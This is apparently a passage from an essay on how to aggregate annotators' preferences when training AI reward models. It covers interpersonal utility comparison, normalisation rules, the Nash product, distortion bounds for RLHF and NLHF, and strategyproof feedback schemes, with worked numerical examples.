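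Shirali and colleagues come closest to arguing for the average. They point out that people's choices don't determine the zero points of their utility scales, and they show that only a weighted sum gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those zero points. This excludes maximin, which requires comparable utility levels. They then choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But the argument about zero points would apply to any positive weights. Equal weights treat Ana and Ben equally only if their units of utility are the same size.

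A defender of pooling could reply that, if k is unknown, giving each person one vote is at least as reasonable as adding up numbers in arbitrary units. This may be a good argument that equal votes are fair under that uncertainty, but a developer who accepts it is still giving mild and strong preferences the same weight.

One of Wojtowicz and colleagues' findings holds without any assumption about k. When they made the annotators' choices nearly noiseless, pooled training left some Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss between the answers would have. Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number can't turn a loss into a gain, and it doesn't change a model trained on noiseless choices. These annotators therefore lose however strongly they feel, but whether their losses outweigh other people's gains depends on k.

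## Aggregating when the common unit is only partly known

A developer who can't find the exact value of k may still be able to rule some values out. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a way to add up utilities using this partial information. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We don't know exactly how Nero's unit of utility compares with theirs. But if each of a million Romans lost as many of their units as Nero gained of his, the fire raised the total only if his unit was worth more than a million of theirs, which hardly anyone would believe.

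### Ranges instead of a single rate

Sen's rule ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher total at every exchange rate we haven't excluded. In Ben's units, X's lead over Y is 2k − 3.

| Values of k still possible | X's lead over Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 3 | 0.2 to 3 | X |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | −2 to −0.2 | Y |
| 1 to 2 | −1 to 1 | No verdict |

Even the last range can be useful when there are other answers. Suppose again that Ana's utilities for X and Y are 5 and 3, and Ben's are 1 and 4. A compromise answer is worth 4.5 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Its total of 4.5k + 3 is higher than X's total of 5k + 1 if k is below 4, and higher than Y's total of 3k + 4 if k is above 0.67. The compromise therefore has the highest total at every rate from 1 to 2, although the developer can't rank X against Y. She can also reject an answer worth 3.2 to Ana and 2 to Ben, because X has a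 higher total throughout the range. Without the compromise, a rule that approves a change only when nobody loses couldn't reject that answer, because Ben prefers it to X and Ana prefers it to Y.

Sen's rule becomes very cautious when there are many annotators. Suppose each person's unit may differ from the developer's best estimate by a factor of up to 1.5. In the worst case, she has overestimated the unit of everyone who prefers X by that factor and underestimated the unit of everyone who prefers Y by the same factor. X is then sure to win only if its estimated gains are more than 2.25 times its estimated losses. If her errors were unrelated, they would mostly cancel out in a large group, and a smaller lead would be safe. But they won't if most of X's supporters come from one culture and share a habit of overstating their feelings.

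Pivato suggests that the range could depend on how alike two people are. In one of his examples, the ratio between two people's units can differ from the expected ratio by a factor of at most c^d, where d is the psychological distance between them and c is a constant above 1. Suppose the developer expects k to be 2, and c is 1.25. If the distance between Ana and Ben is 1, k lies between 1.6 and 2.5, so X wins. If the distance is 2, k lies between about 1.3 and 3.1, which doesn't determine a winner. This fits Schulz's view that neighbours are easier to compare than people from different cultures, but the developer would still need evidence for c and d.

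Rough comparisons can also contradict one another. Pivato uses a result by Pattanaik and Xu to show that, as soon as tastes differ, we can't assume one person is better off than another just because she does better on every measure in a long list. Suppose the measures are accuracy and brevity, that X is more accurate and Y is briefer, and that X′ and Y′ are versions of X and Y that are very slightly better on both measures.

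1. Ana with Y′ is worse off than Ana with X, because she prefers X.
2. Ana with X is worse off than Ben with X′, because X′ is better on both measures.
3. Ben with X′ is worse off than Ben with Y, because he prefers Y.
4. Ben with Y is worse off than Ana with Y′, because Y′ is better on both measures.

Ana with Y′ would therefore be worse off than herself, which is a contradiction. The developer could avoid it by requiring a large enough lead on every measure that no difference in taste could outweigh it.

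Pivato also describes a jury whose members each compare everyone's well-being in their own way. The developer accepts only the comparisons on which all the jurors agree, because majority opinions can form a cycle. If three jurors put k at 1.6, 2 and 3, they all favour X, but a fourth who puts it at 1.4 would prevent a verdict. Jurors who agree may also share a mistake, such as assuming that everyone feels things equally intensely.

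A range for k may reflect ignorance, in which case k has a true value that better evidence could bring us closer to. Or k may have no exact value. Pivato compares the second possibility to relativity, in which some distant events have no order in time, so we couldn't tell which came first even with a perfect clock.

If k does have a true value, the developer might act on the average of the values she thinks possible. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 2.5. The average is 1.75, so X wins. This calculation holds Ben's unit fixed and lets Ana's vary. If the developer holds Ana's unit fixed instead, Ana gains 2 from X and Ben loses 3/k, which is either 3 or 1.2. His average loss is 2.1, so Y wins. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so the developer has to decide whose unit to hold fixed before averaging.

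### Normalisation as a convention

When the evidence doesn't settle the comparison, the developer can choose a convention, such as rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range or the same variance. Suppose a batch of answers includes X and Y but not Z. The largest gap between Ana's utilities for these answers is 4 of her units, and the largest gap between Ben's is 5 of his. The standard deviations are 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben.

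| Rule | Ana's gap between X and Y | Ben's gap | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1.25 | Y |
| Equal variance | 2/1 = 2 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 2 | X |

Although these rules are conventions, evidence about k can make one of them unsuitable. If the developer has good reason to think that k is at least 1.3, she shouldn't use equal range here.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that equal range is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. He is criticizing the theory that a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers, whatever she feels about it. On that theory, people who have their top option are equally well off, and so are people who have their bottom option. If we know only how people rank their options, Hausman thinks we can distinguish just three levels, the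 top, the bottom and everything in between. Cardinal utilities let us place options more precisely, with everyone's best at 1 and everyone's worst at 0. But Hausman considers this rule unfair, and illustrates why with a modest eater and a lover of caviar. He concludes that well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences.

Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman fails to show that equal range is the only possible rule. She adds that his requirement that a theory of well-being allow ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible theories.

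Even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't justify using equal range on a batch of answers. The top and bottom of Ana's utility function are the best and worst of everything she has preferences about. On that scale, the gap between X and Y would be tiny, and the developer could hardly measure it accurately enough to compare it with Ben's. Using equal range on the batch means assuming that the best and worst answers in it are equally far apart for everyone.

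In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the statistical rules that others had proposed and defend equal variance, which they claim most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say".

We can make this idea more precise for two people by asking how closely the combined utility, T = kU_Ana + U_Ben, correlates with each person's own. If σ stands for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between Ana's utilities and Ben's, then

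$$\mathrm{corr}(T, U_{\text{Ana}}) - \mathrm{corr}(T, U_{\text{Ben}}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,(k\,\sigma_{\text{Ana}} - \sigma_{\text{Ben}})}{\sigma_T}$$

Unless Ana and Ben agree completely, their correlations with the total are equal only if kσ_Ana = σ_Ben, which is the equal-variance rule. If their tastes are unrelated, equal variance gives each a correlation of 0.71, while equal range gives Ana 0.53 and Ben 0.85. Ana has less influence under equal range because a few extreme answers determine her range, and she likes most of the others about equally.

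Giving people an equal say is attractive when they have equal claims, but it doesn't show that they care equally. If the developer assumed that they do, she would be making the same assumption as when she divides payments by their standard deviation and adds them up across people.

Equal variance can also make the result depend on an option that everyone likes least. The forum post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example in which one person values options A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3, and another values them at 0, 2 and 1. Equalising the standard deviations makes C beat B by 3.63 to 3.25, but if A turns out to be impossible, B and C tie. Equal range has the same problem. With only two options, either rule gives everyone a gap of the same size, so the sum just counts how many people prefer each one.

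*Intertheoretic utility comparison* explains that this weakness is general. If a normalisation always leads to an outcome where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, it can avoid depending on irrelevant options, or be immune to lying about preferences, only by making one person a dictator.

### Rules that need no common unit

The developer could ignore strength and treat annotators' choices as votes, much as pooled training does when it ranks answers by Borda count. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judge such methods by axioms, conditions that a reasonable voting rule should meet. A familiar axiom in voting theory is that an option everyone prefers to another should rank above it. Ge and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms, and develop new rules with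 strong guarantees.

Aggregating feedback into a reward model differs from an ordinary election because the model may have to score answers by adding up weighted features. If length is the only feature, scores must steadily rise or fall with length, so a medium-length summary can't rank first even if it wins most of its comparisons. New voting rules designed for this problem have to choose from the smaller set of rankings the model can produce. But even a rule that meets demanding axioms can let a large group's mild preference defeat a small group's strong one.

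The Nash product uses cardinal utilities but doesn't require a common unit. It multiplies people's gains over a default outcome instead of adding them. If the default is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, X scores 5 × 1 = 5 and Y scores 3 × 4 = 12, so Y wins. Doubling Ana's utilities doubles both products, so Y still wins.

The result does depend on the default, however. If it is worth −9 to Ben, his gains are 10 and 13. X now scores 50 and Y scores 39, so X wins. The default might be the model's current behaviour or no answer at all, and the developer has to justify her choice. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, mention a version that measures each person's gain from her own minimum. If X and Y are the only answers, both products are then zero, because each answer is somebody's worst. If the model gives X with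 probability p, the product is

$$2p \times 3(1-p)$$

which is highest at p = 0.5. Ana then gains 1 of her units and Ben 1.5 of his. A sum with k at 1.5 would treat those gains as equal, and it would also make X and Y tie. In this example the Nash product therefore works like a sum whose exchange rate comes from the conflict between Ana and Ben, not from evidence about how strongly they feel.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

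Rules that ignore the strength of preferences can choose answers with low average utility. Researchers measure this loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the rule can achieve as little as half of what was possible.

When voters are perfectly consistent, the worst cases are very bad. With m options, the distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance grows at least as fast as m², and Borda's is infinite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain better results by assuming that annotators make mistakes, because people make more of them when they care less. In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve, here written σ, with each gap in utility multiplied by β. A larger β makes choices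 more consistent, and β is the same for everyone. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, when there are many possible answers, is

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's distortion is at most the square of this figure.

| β | How often people pick their favourite when the gap is 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
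|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.0 | 25 |

An example with β = 5 shows why more annotators don't help. Suppose a fifth of annotators value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer wins about half of its comparisons, because its supporters nearly always pick it and the other annotators often pick it by mistake. The other answers also win half of their comparisons against each other. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish the special answer from the others, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. With many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always choose a different one.

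One training method achieves the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other model the developer would allow. One of those rivals is the model with the highest average utility, U*. Gölz and colleagues show that if two models have average utilities U and U*, the first wins at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}U-\ell\,U^*\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

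of their comparisons. Since the NLHF model wins at least half, U/4 must be at least ℓU*. Its distortion, U*/U, is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

Ordinary pooled training can do much worse when the developer requires the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose β is 5 and 3 per cent of annotators value answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. The other 97 per cent value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1. B wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with C, while A wins only 3.2 per cent. If annotators see A and B almost only in comparisons with C, pooled training scores B above A, although A's average utility is more than six times as high. This wrong ranking does no harm if the model can give C, but if its earlier behaviour almost never included C, it has to choose between A and B, and training pushes it towards B. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion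 can grow exponentially with β. Their proof requires the answers that annotators compare to differ greatly from those the model usually gives, and they leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match.

These figures depend on the assumption that everyone has the same β. In the example with the special answer, suppose the larger group's true β is 1 and its members value the other answers at 0.5 instead of 0.1. Their choices would be the same, because 1 × 0.5 = 5 × 0.1. But the other answers' average utility would now be 0.4, twice that of the special answer. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 caps everyone's strength of preference in a common unit, though people's ranges can still differ. Once the developer has chosen a scale, she can therefore use a bound on distortion to work out how much welfare she might lose, but she can't use the bound to work out which scale is right.

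If the model can give different people different answers, the developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving Ana X and Ben Y, whatever the value of k. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the NLHF guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the group where it was highest averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF. The test treated the ratings as utilities, so it assumed that a rating point meant the same to everyone. People within a group may also disagree, and some decisions, such as whether a model should refuse a dangerous request, can't vary with each user's taste.

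### Exaggeration and truthful reports

A developer who counts strength gives annotators a reason to exaggerate it. When Ana rated X at 60 and Y at 40, and Ben rated them at 60 and 90, Y won by 30 points to 20. If Ana lowers her rating of Y to 20, X wins by 40 to 30. Ben can respond by rating X at 0 and Y at 100. If everybody rates at the extremes like this, every gap is 100 points and the developer is only counting how many people prefer each option.

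Rescaling limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. In the equal-range example, Ana can rate Y as low as the answer she likes least. Her gap between X and Y then becomes 1 against Ben's 0.6, so X wins. She can no longer influence the choice between Y and her least favourite answer, but that doesn't matter to her if the developer would never choose the latter.

Park and colleagues asked how to make honest reporting the best strategy for annotators who state their support for each answer as percentages that add up to 100. In their example, one annotator gives the first of two answers 60 per cent, and everyone else gives it 20. The developer takes each answer's lowest support and rescales the results to add up to 100, so the first answer gets 33 per cent. If the first annotator claims 87 per cent instead of 60, that answer gets the 60 per cent the annotator wanted.

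The proposed solution is to charge each annotator for the loss she causes the others. The developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Ana's charge is the amount by which the total distance from the other annotators' reports would have been smaller if the developer had ignored hers. Suppose Ana's true view is 88 per cent for X and Ben gives it 5 per cent. With a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, combining these percentages is equivalent to averaging the gaps of 2 and −3 that they imply in the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows what happens if Ana exaggerates.

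| Ana's report for X | Combined result | Distance from Ana's true view | Ana's charge | Her total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 38% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| 99% | 69% | 0.13 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

If Ana exaggerates, the result moves closer to her view, but her charge rises by more than that improvement is worth to her. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each annotator's best choice under this scheme, whatever the others report. They concede that most existing training doesn't impose such charges, but suggest that a government could impose them through taxes, or a company could by paying annotators less.

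The charges don't reveal k. The scheme uses the same measure of distance for everyone, so it assumes a result equally far from Ana's view and Ben's is equally bad for both. Like the comparisons of payments, it also assumes a dollar matters equally to everyone. If people reported honestly, the developer would learn what each person wants, but she would still be assuming how much it matters to them.

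Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a solution without payments. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting. In one of their examples, two annotators judge answers on two features, say accuracy and warmth. The first annotator cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. When the two annotators' scores are added, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes accuracy, the balanced answer's total falls to 0.5, and the accurate answer wins with its 0.75. They also show that a single annotator can ruin the result almost completely by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

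They also prove that, with n annotators, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/n of the best possible total in the worst case. The proof uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth almost 1, and value everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of nearly 100, but following one person's favourite gives only about 1.

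To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by becoming warmer without becoming less accurate. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model cautiously, to allow for errors in the estimates. If three annotators give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 even if the third claims 50 or the first claims −50.

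The developer learns the weights from a limited number of choices, so an annotator may still gain a little by lying, but the upper bound on that gain falls as she judges more answers. The method may also need more data, because the guaranteed upper bound on estimation error is proportional to the number of annotators, even if they all want the same thing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best possible average as the numbers of annotators and judgements increase. The proof relies on the median approaching the average, which is reasonable if preferences are symmetric. In the Pell Grant example, however, the median user loses 1 unit while the average gain is 3.2, and hiring more annotators doesn't close that gap. The method discounts a very large gain whether or not the person reporting it is exaggerating, so it would leave out the information about grants.
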